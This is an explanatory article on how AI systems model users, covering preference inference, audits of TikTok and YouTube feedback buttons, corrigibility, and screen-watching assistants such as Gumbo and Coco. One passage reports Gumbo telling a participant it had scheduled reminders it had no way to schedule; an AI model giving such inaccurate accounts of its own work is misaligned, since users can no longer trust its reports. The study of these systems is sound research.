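# Predicting what users want versus understanding it and accepting correction

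## Prediction, understanding and correction as separate abilities

Many AI systems model the people who use them. A video app estimates which clip a viewer will watch to the end, a shop estimates what a customer will buy next, and a chat assistant adapts its answers to what a user has told it before. Engineers usually judge these models by how well they predict behaviour. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and AI safety also ask whether a system that predicts a person well understands what the person is trying to do, and whether the person can correct it when it is wrong.

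A household assistant that orders food might correctly predict that its user will buy takeaway this Friday, because she has done so on 50 of the last 52 Fridays. By late afternoon it has opened a menu on her phone, but she is trying to stop buying takeaway because of the cost. The app lets her choose a different restaurant or a later delivery, but it has no option for ending the habit. If she gives in, her order confirms the prediction. If she dismisses the menu, the assistant counts one more skipped Friday against 50 orders and offers again next week.

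This assistant can predict the user's choices but does not represent the user's goal of spending less. It also cannot update when corrected. An assistant that could update would still have to act on the update, for instance by leaving the menu closed on Friday and suggesting something quick to cook.

Each of these abilities can exist without the others. A paper menu on the fridge predicts nothing, but the user can still throw it away. A chat assistant might acknowledge that the user is cutting down, repeat this accurately whenever she asks, and still place her usual order. Researchers who test social abilities in AI similarly distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what another agent believes or will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own actions to that agent).

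### What systems learn from

A person has a preference when they would rather have one thing than another. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person does, such as the fifty Friday orders. A *stated preference* is one that the person reports in words, such as "I want to stop". A *predictive user model* is any representation that a system learns from data about a person and uses to forecast what that person will choose, say or approve of. It may draw on both kinds of preference, but behaviour tends to dominate because it is far more plentiful than statements.

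The classic example is a feed that records which posts someone opened or lingered on, predicts how likely they are to engage with each new post, and ranks the posts by that prediction. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the weakness of this approach with an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen based on what its owner eats. It reliably restocks the milk, but it also replaces the small bags of Doritos, which the owner bought as a compromise with herself, with larger and larger ones, because she eats whatever is there. They call this an inversion problem because the designer cares about a mental state that the data do not record and has to infer it from behaviour. A submarine's sonar similarly turns echo times into distances, but this works only because physicists know how sound travels in water, and without that knowledge, more echoes would not help.

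They also cite an audit of Facebook in which users' revealed preferences differed from their stated ones. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it did the same between Hindus and Muslims, even after the auditors controlled for interest in the content. When the auditors asked users, they said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern.

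A company can run into this trouble even if it wants its users to be happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a mathematical model that splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items give it nothing, while every item in the session means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. If *p* is zero, longer sessions mean happier users.

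Now suppose that *q* is 0.9, *W* is 1 and an item is worth 2 on average. The reflective self wants ten items, and the impulsive self adds *p*/(1 − *p*) more:

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (*p*) | Average session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 items | 1 |
| 0.95 | 29 items | −9 |

A user who foresees the outcome in the last row stays away altogether. A company that tracked only session length would have seen steady improvement until she deleted the app.

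Ratings are another source of evidence. Using them involves a *reward function*, a rule that represents what a person or a machine is after by giving each outcome a number. For the user with the takeaway habit, a reward function might give a home-cooked Friday dinner 3 points and a delivered one 1 point. Nobody can write such a rule by hand for "a good answer", so developers train a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's ratings to score answers the way those people would. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat assistants, the reward model then scores many more answers that no person looks at, and training pushes the assistant towards answers with high scores. A reward model is therefore also a predictive user model, except that it predicts the approval of whoever gave the ratings.

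Both ratings and choices need some formula that turns them into numbers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)])

The probability that a person picks option *c* is proportional to exp(β · E[U(*c*)]), where E[U(*c*)] is the option's expected value to them. The parameter β sets how reliably they pick the better option. They choose at random when β is zero, and almost always choose the best option when β is large. The formula can also be used to infer values from choices. With β at 1, 50 takeaway orders in 52 weeks imply that the user values takeaway about 3.2 points more than cooking. This user actually values cooking more, but the formula can't detect that from the orders alone, because they fit both a pleasure and a habit that someone wants to break.

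Users can tell a system their preferences directly in conversation. Some chat assistants also store short notes from earlier conversations, such as "vegetarian" or "prefers brief answers", and insert them into later ones. A note can be right when it is stored and wrong six months later.

Finally, a system can watch someone work, on a screen or in a room. Quanta Magazine described a two-armed robot at the University of Texas at Austin that watched a person lay a table. After seeing one fork placed to the left of a plate, the robot could not tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or at that spot on the table. It needed a few more demonstrations, and algorithms that track their own uncertainty, to determine which was right.

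### Testing for understanding

Three questions make the vague phrase "understanding a user" testable. Does the system's model of the user stay accurate when circumstances change? Does the system use that model to decide what to do, as well as what to answer? When the user corrects the system, does it change the part of the model that was wrong?

Correction is easy to underrate. When the user says that she is trying to stop, the assistant's forecast that she will be tempted on Friday should stay about the same, because the assistant needs it to help her. It should also remember that she likes noodles. But it should change its record of her goal and, as a result, the menu it shows on her phone. An assistant that responds by lowering its estimate of an order from 96% to 94% has misunderstood her, and so has one that stops mentioning food.

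These questions test performance, an approach that Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, call ability-based. They contrast it with model-based accounts, on which understanding depends on what a system has inside. They compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes it from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Only the second program can answer when the time is not in the table. Both accounts can therefore favour it, but an ability-based test has to include unfamiliar cases to show its advantage.

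In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained it on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this well. This one predicted the forces poorly, and the law of gravity its predictions implied was nonsensical and varied with the slice of data. A lack of data is not an obvious explanation, since *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that looks for the cause of the failure, puts the training set at up to 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such models divide their data.

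Their results on the board game Othello are closer to the problem of modelling people. The networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, and much less according to the position on the board, so they could treat two different positions as alike if both allowed the same moves. By analogy, a system trained only to predict the next order would gain little accuracy by distinguishing a user who loves takeaway from one who is trying to give it up, as long as both keep ordering. The experiments show that accurate prediction can come without the underlying structure, but because the networks were small and specialised, they don't establish how often this happens in large general models.

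More direct evidence comes from Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than 10 million decisions by some 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024) reports that it predicted people's choices better than cognitive models built for the particular tasks. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A system that followed this order would have stopped resembling the human participants, but Centaur still predicted their choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding suspect that it relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

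The experiment is suggestive but not decisive. Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, so they had some effect. The altered text also contained the participant's earlier choices, which were not all "J", so a good predictor of that participant might reasonably discount the instruction. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the result does not refute the research programme but shifts the burden of proof.

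### The view that prediction is understanding

Some researchers reject the contrast between prediction and understanding. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that doing this well enough requires a grasp of the reality that produced the text, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of any people who wrote it. A table of past cases does not cover new ones, so a predictor that keeps succeeding on new cases must have found something shorter and more general that generates the right answers, and on this view understanding requires nothing more.

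The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* offers an argument for that last step. He describes a fellow student who memorised a logic proof for an exam and would have been lost had he forgotten a single line, whereas a trained logician remembers a few principles and rebuilds the proof from them. Wilkenfeld holds that understanding consists in having such a compact core and being able to rebuild the details from it, although he offers this as an account of human understanding and doubts that every compression a computer might use would count. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) goes further and holds that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He argues that if no test can tell real understanding from fake, people should drop the idea of fake understanding.

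The view depends on how much prediction counts as "enough". The Friday assistant predicts one kind of event under one set of conditions, and a crude count of past orders is sufficient for that. To predict what the user would say about her spending in January, or whether she would thank an app for hiding the menu, it would need to represent something very like her goal. So the view is plausible for a very general predictor, but it gives little reason to credit a narrow one with understanding. Kleinberg et al. would resist even the general version if it relied only on more behavioural data, since better forecasts of what people do need not bring clearer inferences about what they want. Text gives a language model more evidence of what people want than clicks do, because people write about their regrets as well as acting on their impulses. Even a system that fully understood someone's goals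 might not act on them, and the difference between knowing human values and caring about them is the subject of a separate dispute.

### Correction

A user makes a *correction* by telling or showing a system that its model of the user, or its current action, is wrong. For example, a user can correct the model by saying "I'm trying to stop", or correct the action by pressing "cancel order". Either correction works only if it arrives in time and the system responds to it.

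The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained early on why this matters. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that if people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", they had better be sure that the goal they build into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". An imperfect goal is tolerable in a machine that people can interrupt, but it becomes dangerous as interruption gets harder.

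Wiener also saw that people need to know when to use an off switch, so having one is not enough. In his example, a machine runs a bottle factory for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. The takeaway assistant creates the same problem on a small scale if its user discovers the cost only when the credit card bill arrives.

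Two further terms describe how a system responds to correction. *Deference* means letting a person's decision stand when it differs from the system's own estimate of what is best. If an assistant calculates that its user would enjoy a curry after a hard week, but she declines, it does not order one. Deference alone does not settle which of her decisions counts if she bans takeaway on Sunday and asks for it on Friday. *Corrigibility* is a broader disposition to let the people responsible for a system correct, change or stop it, and to help them do so. If she cancels an order, a corrigible assistant would carry out the cancellation and also mention the standing order at a second restaurant that she had forgotten about.

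In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the word in a wide sense that includes keeping people informed about what the system is doing and helping them find out whether they built the right one. He also argues that corrigibility requires rather little predictive skill. A system does not need a very accurate model of people's preferences to work out that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they do not want it to lie to them. If he is right, an assistant that often guesses wrong about what its user wants could still be easy to correct. His argument mostly covers situations like those the system met in training, and it sets aside whether the system's predictions stay reliable elsewhere.

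## TikTok's For You feed: quick to infer an interest, slow to drop it

A video feed can have the opposite combination, predicting people well but being awkward to correct. TikTok's home screen, the For You page, plays one short video after another to more than a billion people a month. On older social networks, users chose whom to follow, and if they lost interest in a subject, they could unfollow the people who posted about it. TikTok's feed relies much more on behaviour, such as how long a person watches each video, so there may be nobody to unfollow. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's advice that the best way to shape the feed is "to simply use and enjoy the app".

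Feeds like TikTok's rank videos by prediction. Facebook's system puts the posts it predicts a user will find most relevant and valuable at the top, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Such systems have to estimate value from what they can record. At YouTube, this includes clicks, watch time, survey responses, sharing, likes and dislikes, according to a company vice president quoted in the Deccan Herald in 2022.

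Suppose a feed expects a viewer to watch 25 seconds of a clip about a new cancer treatment and 10 seconds of a clip about pasta. If the feed ranks mostly by watch time, it shows the cancer clip first, and if she watches it to the end, it moves similar clips up too. It records the same 25 seconds whether she enjoyed the clip, was frightened by it, or was checking whether it was true. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) describes someone who reads everything about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep returning to the illness. Trattner, who studies news recommender systems, accepts that watch time is only one signal among many, but argues that it measures attention, and people pay attention to many things they would rather not see again.

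### An experiment with cloned accounts

Testing whether a feed responds to someone's objection is hard. If a user's cooking videos stop appearing after she presses a button, the cause could be the button, something else she watched, or chance. Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University dealt with this by copying accounts. They ran TikTok's Android app on simulated phones and recorded the messages it sends to TikTok's servers about what an account has watched. They then altered these messages to appear to come from a new account and sent them again. The new account acquired the same viewing history without playing any videos.

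To check that this worked, the team made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and compared them with the original and with three fresh accounts. They used a hidden function in the app to fetch each account's next 200 recommendations without watching or skipping any, because either would have changed the feed. All four clones received far more cooking videos than the fresh accounts, and the team found no statistically significant difference between the clones and the original.

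Two clones still see different videos because the feed is partly random. But if clones that press a button receive fewer cooking videos than clones that do not, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance, the button is the likely cause. A survey of ordinary users could not establish whether the button caused the difference.

The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Every run had three phases of 200 videos:

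1. **Personalisation.** An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic and skipping the others within two seconds.
2. **Disinterest.** Clones of that account either skipped every video or marked the ones on the topic "Not Interested".
3. **Resumption.** Some of the clones went back to watching videos on the topic, while others kept objecting.

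A language model classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions, hashtags and creator profiles. Its labels matched those of human raters about 94% to 96% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably too low.

The feed picked up the new interests quickly. In the examples that Kaplan and colleagues report, 89 of the 200 videos (44.5%) were about the topic by the end of the first phase for cooking and betting each, and 76 for fitness. Accounts that skipped everything received 17 videos about cooking, three about fitness and three about betting (1.5%).

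Before the full second phase, the team ran a smaller test with six clones of one cooking account. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them and two marked them "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that marked videos "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts with no cooking history. Because the clones ran side by side, 30.5% is an estimate of cooking's share of the feed had no videos been skipped or marked, rather than a measurement from before those actions began.

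Both methods also reduced on-topic content in the fifteen full runs. The button worked better than skipping in ten of them, and the team found no clear difference in the other five. The accounts that used the button watched each on-topic video before marking it, so the feed received both a long watch time and an explicit objection for the same video. The objection generally outweighed the watch time, at least for as long as the account kept marking videos. A person would first have to find the button, though, and it appears only in the Share menu or after a long press on the video.

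### When the accounts started watching again

In the third phase, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the effect of the objection lasted. They counted a "relapse" when an account that had gone back to watching the topic received significantly more videos about it than a matching account that was still objecting.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
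| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The button prevented a topic's return more often than skipping did, but not always. Five runs per topic are too few to say much about differences between topics. Betting may have returned less often simply because it is rarer on TikTok, since an account can resume watching a topic only if videos about it still appear in the feed. This scarcity could also explain part of the button's advantage, because accounts that used it usually entered the last phase with fewer on-topic videos in their feeds. The researchers had limited the second phase to 200 videos partly to avoid removing the topic from feeds entirely.

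A relapse is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have taken up cooking again and would be irritated by a feed that ignored this, but someone who starts watching betting videos again may be trying to stop gambling and have had a bad evening. Watch time doesn't distinguish these cases, which is a general problem with inferring goals from choices. The earlier "Not Interested" presses are evidence about which case it is, but in five of the fifteen runs they were not enough to keep the topic away. We would expect this if the feed treats a press as strong but temporary evidence about what to show next, though the experiment can't confirm that because it recorded only the videos shown.

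The accounts also behaved more simply than people do. Each showed interest in only one topic, never liked a video or followed anyone, and never took up a new interest to replace the old one. A person who gives up betting videos and starts watching gardening videos gives the feed something else to offer, so she might see fewer unwanted videos than the accounts did. But she might also see more, because few people would object to every unwanted video while watching 200 videos. The researchers add that a statistically significant drop can still fall short of what a user expects, so their results are compatible with complaints that the button does not work.

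### An earlier audit of YouTube

Complaints of this kind go back years. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls for the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet. Their browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube and randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. The button sent YouTube one of its own feedback messages, such as "dislike" or "not interested", for some groups and did nothing for the placebo group. According to Mozilla's description of the method, *Quantitative study*, the analysis covered 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video.

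The team counted a later recommendation as "bad" if it resembled a video that the participant had rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model estimated similarity for the rest. Mozilla reported the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented:

| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
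| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Tubefilter (2022) reported some of the underlying rates: 39% in the placebo group, 35% for "dislike" and "not interested", and 28% for removal from the watch history. These rates come from pairs that Mozilla considered high-risk, so 39% is not the share of all YouTube recommendations that were unwanted. One participant removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of similar medical stories, including one about a man who had swallowed a fishbone.

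YouTube rejected the findings. Its spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because this could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not considered how the company's systems work. The first point has some force, since someone who rejects a video may dislike the presenter but still be interested in the subject. Mozilla acknowledged that pressing a button once need not suppress a whole topic, and that what people watched afterwards might justify some of the recommendations. The participants had also chosen to install Mozilla's tool, so they may not represent YouTube's users.

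However, the objection does not explain why people who sent YouTube a "not interested" message went on to see nearly as many similar videos as people in the placebo group, whose button did nothing. If YouTube intended the control to have such a narrow effect, users had little way to tell from its label.

On TikTok, the cooking clones that used "Not Interested" received 84% fewer cooking videos than those that kept watching. Mozilla measured an 11% reduction for the YouTube button of the same name. This gap does not show that TikTok's button works better, because the TikTok accounts pressed it on every cooking video they were shown, whereas a volunteer on YouTube might reject one video and carry on as before. The two audits also measured different outcomes, several years apart.

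### How far ahead a user has to plan

Unlike an automated account, a person who skips a tempting video gives up a small pleasure now in the hope of a better feed later. Shirali (2025) uses a mathematical model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* to work out when skipping is worthwhile.

As in the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, the user has a deliberate self, which decides whether to start on an item, and an impulsive self, which decides how long to continue. The deliberate self first commits to a policy on how often to accept each kind of item. The algorithm then chooses the response that keeps her engaged for as long as possible. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits and the other adapts.

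In one of Shirali's examples, a user wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She listens longer when the singer comes on, so the platform gains more from playing the singer. Suppose a round of calm music is worth 10 to her and a round of the singer is worth 8. Many other listeners want the singer, and if she always accepts the singer too, the algorithm will treat her as it treats them. If she refuses, she gets nothing in that round, but she shows that she wants calm music and gets it from then on.

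Whether she should refuse depends on γ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much she values the next round compared with this one. Accepting the singer indefinitely is worth 8/(1 − γ) to her. Refusing once and then listening to calm music is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusal is therefore better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali restates this as a condition on the user's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds that she takes into account:

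1/(1 − γ) > *r*(wanted) / (*r*(wanted) − *r*(tempting))

Here *r* is the value of a round to the user. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, she has to look more than five rounds ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, she has to look more than 20 rounds ahead, because each later round of calm music makes up for so little of what she gave up. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm keeps optimizing its own objective. The threshold applies when other users' habits push the algorithm strongly towards the tempting item. If enough listeners share her wish for calm music, she can steer the algorithm more easily.

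A button can shorten the horizon, even though pressing it takes a little effort and brings no direct benefit. Without a button, she can only tell the algorithm what she wants by refusing the singer. With one, she can press it and still accept the singer some of the time, as long as she refuses often enough that the platform gains more by offering calm music. If she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, she can accept the singer just under half the time. If the effort of pressing subtracts 1 from her payoff, the first round is worth about 3 to her (half of 8, minus 1) instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. If it subtracts 4, the advantage disappears. Making the button hard to find therefore reduces its benefit.

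The theory makes the simplifying assumptions that users know what each item is worth to them, that the algorithm knows their strategies, and that what they want stays the same throughout a session. It therefore explains little about relapse, which involves a later change in behaviour. TikTok's button usually worked better than skipping, as the model would suggest, but the cloned accounts followed a script and had no preferences to trade off. Shirali also mentions a more direct remedy, in which the platform stops maximising engagement and aims for users' long-term benefit. The platform would then have to infer that benefit, and behaviour is an unreliable guide to it.

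### Instructions in the user's own words

Since late 2025, Meta has introduced controls that let people describe what they want. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", launched for its short videos in December 2025, lets users see and edit part of the system's model of them. Tessa Lyons, an Instagram vice president, said in Good Morning America's *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature* (2025) that AI summarises each user's interests from their activity, and that users can remove any it gets wrong.

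Users can also add topics or name things they want to see less of. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that the feed seemed to adjust surprisingly quickly but labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. Such errors matter more when someone wants to remove a topic, since a mislabelled betting clip could get past a request for no betting.

Threads, Meta's network for short text posts, followed in February 2026 with "Dear Algo". A user writes a public post that begins with those words and asks for more or less of something. The request changes the feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Facebook added its own version of "Your Algorithm" on 13 October 2026. Language models interpret users' written requests, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session.

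Users can make distinctions in a written request that they can't make with a button. Trattner gives the example of a reader who wants to keep her local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos. Pressing "Not Interested" on a video of a flood would not show whether she objected to the newspaper, the flood or the style of coverage.

Meta's descriptions suggest that an instruction is one more signal and does not override behaviour. Trattner reports that Facebook's system combines instructions with the signals it already has. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, writes that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that if users engage with many of the posts they asked for, this should teach the main algorithm to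 keep showing them. A "Dear Algo" request therefore works as a three-day trial, and whether its effect continues depends on the user's behaviour.

Weighing a user's request against her behaviour is reasonable when she adds a topic. If she asks for podcasts and then skips every post about them, she probably wanted fewer than she thought. The same approach is harder to defend when she removes a topic. If she asks for no betting videos and then watches one, the system may start showing her more, which is what she was trying to prevent. But a system that always followed the oldest instruction would make mistakes too, because people change their minds and forget what they once asked for. Chat assistants have a similar problem with outdated stored preferences.

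### Testing whether a correction lasts

Trattner proposes making the scope and duration of a request explicit. Reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and a platform should show which one it has registered. A pause should last for the stated time, even if the user reads a related article, unless she deliberately ends it. A softer "show less" request can keep adapting to her behaviour. She should also be able to remove one inferred interest without losing the accounts she follows, and to see what will replace it.

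He proposes that auditors test such corrections over time. They would check whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" makes a topic rarer than in a suitable comparison feed. They would also ask whether people understand the new feed and can change their choices again.

For the comparison, an auditor could clone an account with a history of watching betting videos and request a month without them on one copy. A week later, the auditor would play the same betting clip on both copies. If betting videos then returned to the recommendations on the copy with the request, the pause would have failed, and the difference between the two feeds would show the request's effect. The relapse test on TikTok comes close to this, but "Not Interested" has no stated duration, so TikTok breaks no clear promise if a topic returns after someone presses the button.

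Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the platforms it covers to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users choose between them directly. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer a version of each recommender that works without profiling. Users can switch to that version when a feed is wrong about their interests, but they also lose everything it got right. Neither article creates a general right to a full reset.

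The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to what Trattner wants. They recommend resets that are complete and permanent, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when assessing whether platforms meet their duties to protect minors. Trattner would extend the principle of lasting effects to adults, and he sees an opportunity to do so in the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that the Commission was still preparing in November 2026. He adds that safe default settings would still be needed alongside better controls, because many people never open the menu.

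## User models built from screen activity, and whether the user can edit them

A TikTok viewer cannot read the app's model of her, so to correct it she has to press a button and see whether the feed changes. Some newer systems write their model of the user in ordinary sentences, which she can read and edit. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one called the General User Model, or GUM. It learns from whatever appears on a person's screen, because a model built inside one app misses too much. A film recommender may have data on what someone likes to watch, but not on the deadline she has tonight.

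### From screenshots to propositions

The GUM takes screenshots as the user types and clicks. An AI model that can process images describes in writing what was on the screen and what the user did. A privacy filter tries to block anything the user would not want recorded, such as a banking password. A language model then reads the rest and writes *propositions*, short statements about the user. It gives each one a reason, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date.

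Suppose a wedding invitation appears on the screen. The model writes that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with a confidence of 1.0. It also writes that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of only 0.4 because this is a guess.

The GUM compares each new proposition with related older ones and revises them if necessary. For example, Shaikh's own GUM recorded that he looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and later that he had sent some to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then merged the two into one proposition, that ice cream recipes regularly distracted him, with a confidence of 10. Contradictory evidence can lower a score.

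Shaikh and colleagues also built Gumbo, an assistant that uses these propositions to offer help before the user asks. In the wedding example, the GUM infers that the user is probably going to a wedding in Chicago (0.8), owns no suitable formal wear (0.6) and needs to budget (0.5). Gumbo can then suggest looking for a cheap suit rental in Chicago, run the search itself and present the results. It does not order the suit, because that would be hard to undo.

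Gumbo interrupts the user only if the expected benefit is high enough. Let *P* be the probability that the user would value the suggestion and *B* the benefit if so. *C*(interrupt) is the cost of an unwanted interruption, and *C*(miss) is the cost of staying silent when the user would have wanted help. Gumbo's rule then amounts to interrupting when:

*P* > *C*(interrupt) / (*B* + *C*(interrupt) + *C*(miss))

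If the benefit of a suggestion is 5, the harm of interrupting is 3 and the harm of missing the chance is 2, Gumbo makes the suggestion when *P* is above 0.3. If the user is about to give a talk and the harm of interrupting is 21, the threshold rises to 0.75. The language model estimates all these quantities from the propositions, so a false proposition can lead to both bad suggestions and badly timed ones.

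### Accuracy and usefulness

In the first evaluation, 18 people each fed their last 200 emails into a GUM and judged a sample of its propositions. They rated 76% as accurate, including all those with the highest confidence score. Simpler versions of the system were about as accurate (73% and 74%), but participants preferred the full version's propositions.

The full system's confidence scores were also better. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 for a correct proposition, 0 for an incorrect one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, while a version that could not search its older propositions scored 0.36. The full system still made some confident mistakes. For example, one participant's GUM treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's interests.

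Five people then used Gumbo for five days, and on the first day it only observed. They rated 79% of its propositions as accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues call this calibrated, which seems generous, since assigning 50% confidence to every proposition would score better, at 0.25. Most of the error came from low confidence in true propositions. That is safer than overconfidence, but it makes the confidence scores less useful for deciding when to act.

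Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant received a plan for moving house that took account of her budget, roommate and move-in date. About a fifth of the suggestions had the right idea but were poorly carried out. For instance, Gumbo reported that it had scheduled reminders for one participant when it had no way to do so. Two of the five participants wanted to keep using the system. All five knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance, so they may have been unusually well disposed towards it.

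One participant's GUM had recorded that he enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo limited its help with his honeymoon to a few ideas and left the itinerary to him. He liked this approach.

A GUM would have an advantage over the takeaway assistant because it would have access to the user's budget spreadsheet as well as her Friday orders. It would still have to choose which of the two to act on. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, joking that an accurate model might help someone cancel meetings with an adviser to make time for ice cream.

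### When to help and how to help

In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) test these two decisions separately. They recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and identified the moments when people turned to an AI chatbot. In the "when" task, a model gets the previous five minutes of activity and predicts whether the user needs help now. In the "how" task, it predicts what kind of help the user needs, such as finding information or writing code. Guessing would get about half of the "when" answers right, because the benchmark also includes similar moments when the user did not turn to a chatbot.

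| Model | When to help | What kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on synthetic data | 62.1% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real data | 74.0% | 42.1% |

After training on only 741 real examples, a small model outperformed much larger ones without that training. More capable models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what is possible now. The benchmark treats opening a chatbot as the sign that someone needs help, but a person might open one and still dislike being interrupted, or want help without thinking to ask. Tang and colleagues leave a study with live users to future work.

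*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study with Coco, a desktop assistant that builds on GUM propositions. Coco also infers the user's immediate goal and learns when to offer help. It counts a suggestion as a success if the user engages with it and as a failure if she rejects it. It also looks back for missed opportunities, such as times when she kept repeating the same operation. One version of Coco turns these lessons into written rules, while another adjusts the model's numerical weights.

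Shao and colleagues first tested Coco on a benchmark in which a language model played four users with different attitudes to help. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of suggestions the users wanted with the share of their needs the assistant caught. A perfect score is 1.

| Model inside Coco | No personalisation | Given a description of the user | After learning (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|
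| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The description in the middle column was the text the simulated user worked from. Even with this correct account of the person, the models were often poor at judging when she wanted help. Learning from examples helped more, though it did not help every user. With the smaller Qwen model, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to about 25%, and for one of the more reserved users the description worked better than learning.

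Ten people then used Coco for a week, and an approximate F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The score doesn't count times when someone wanted help but did not ask for it. All ten used the version that learned, so part of the improvement could come from people getting used to the assistant. One of the researchers examined the rules Coco had learned during their own week of using it. On the second day, Coco had learned that a good time to offer help was when a "TODO" was visible. By the fifth, it offered help only when the user was filling in the "TODO", not when scrolling through the document.

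### Editing a written proposition

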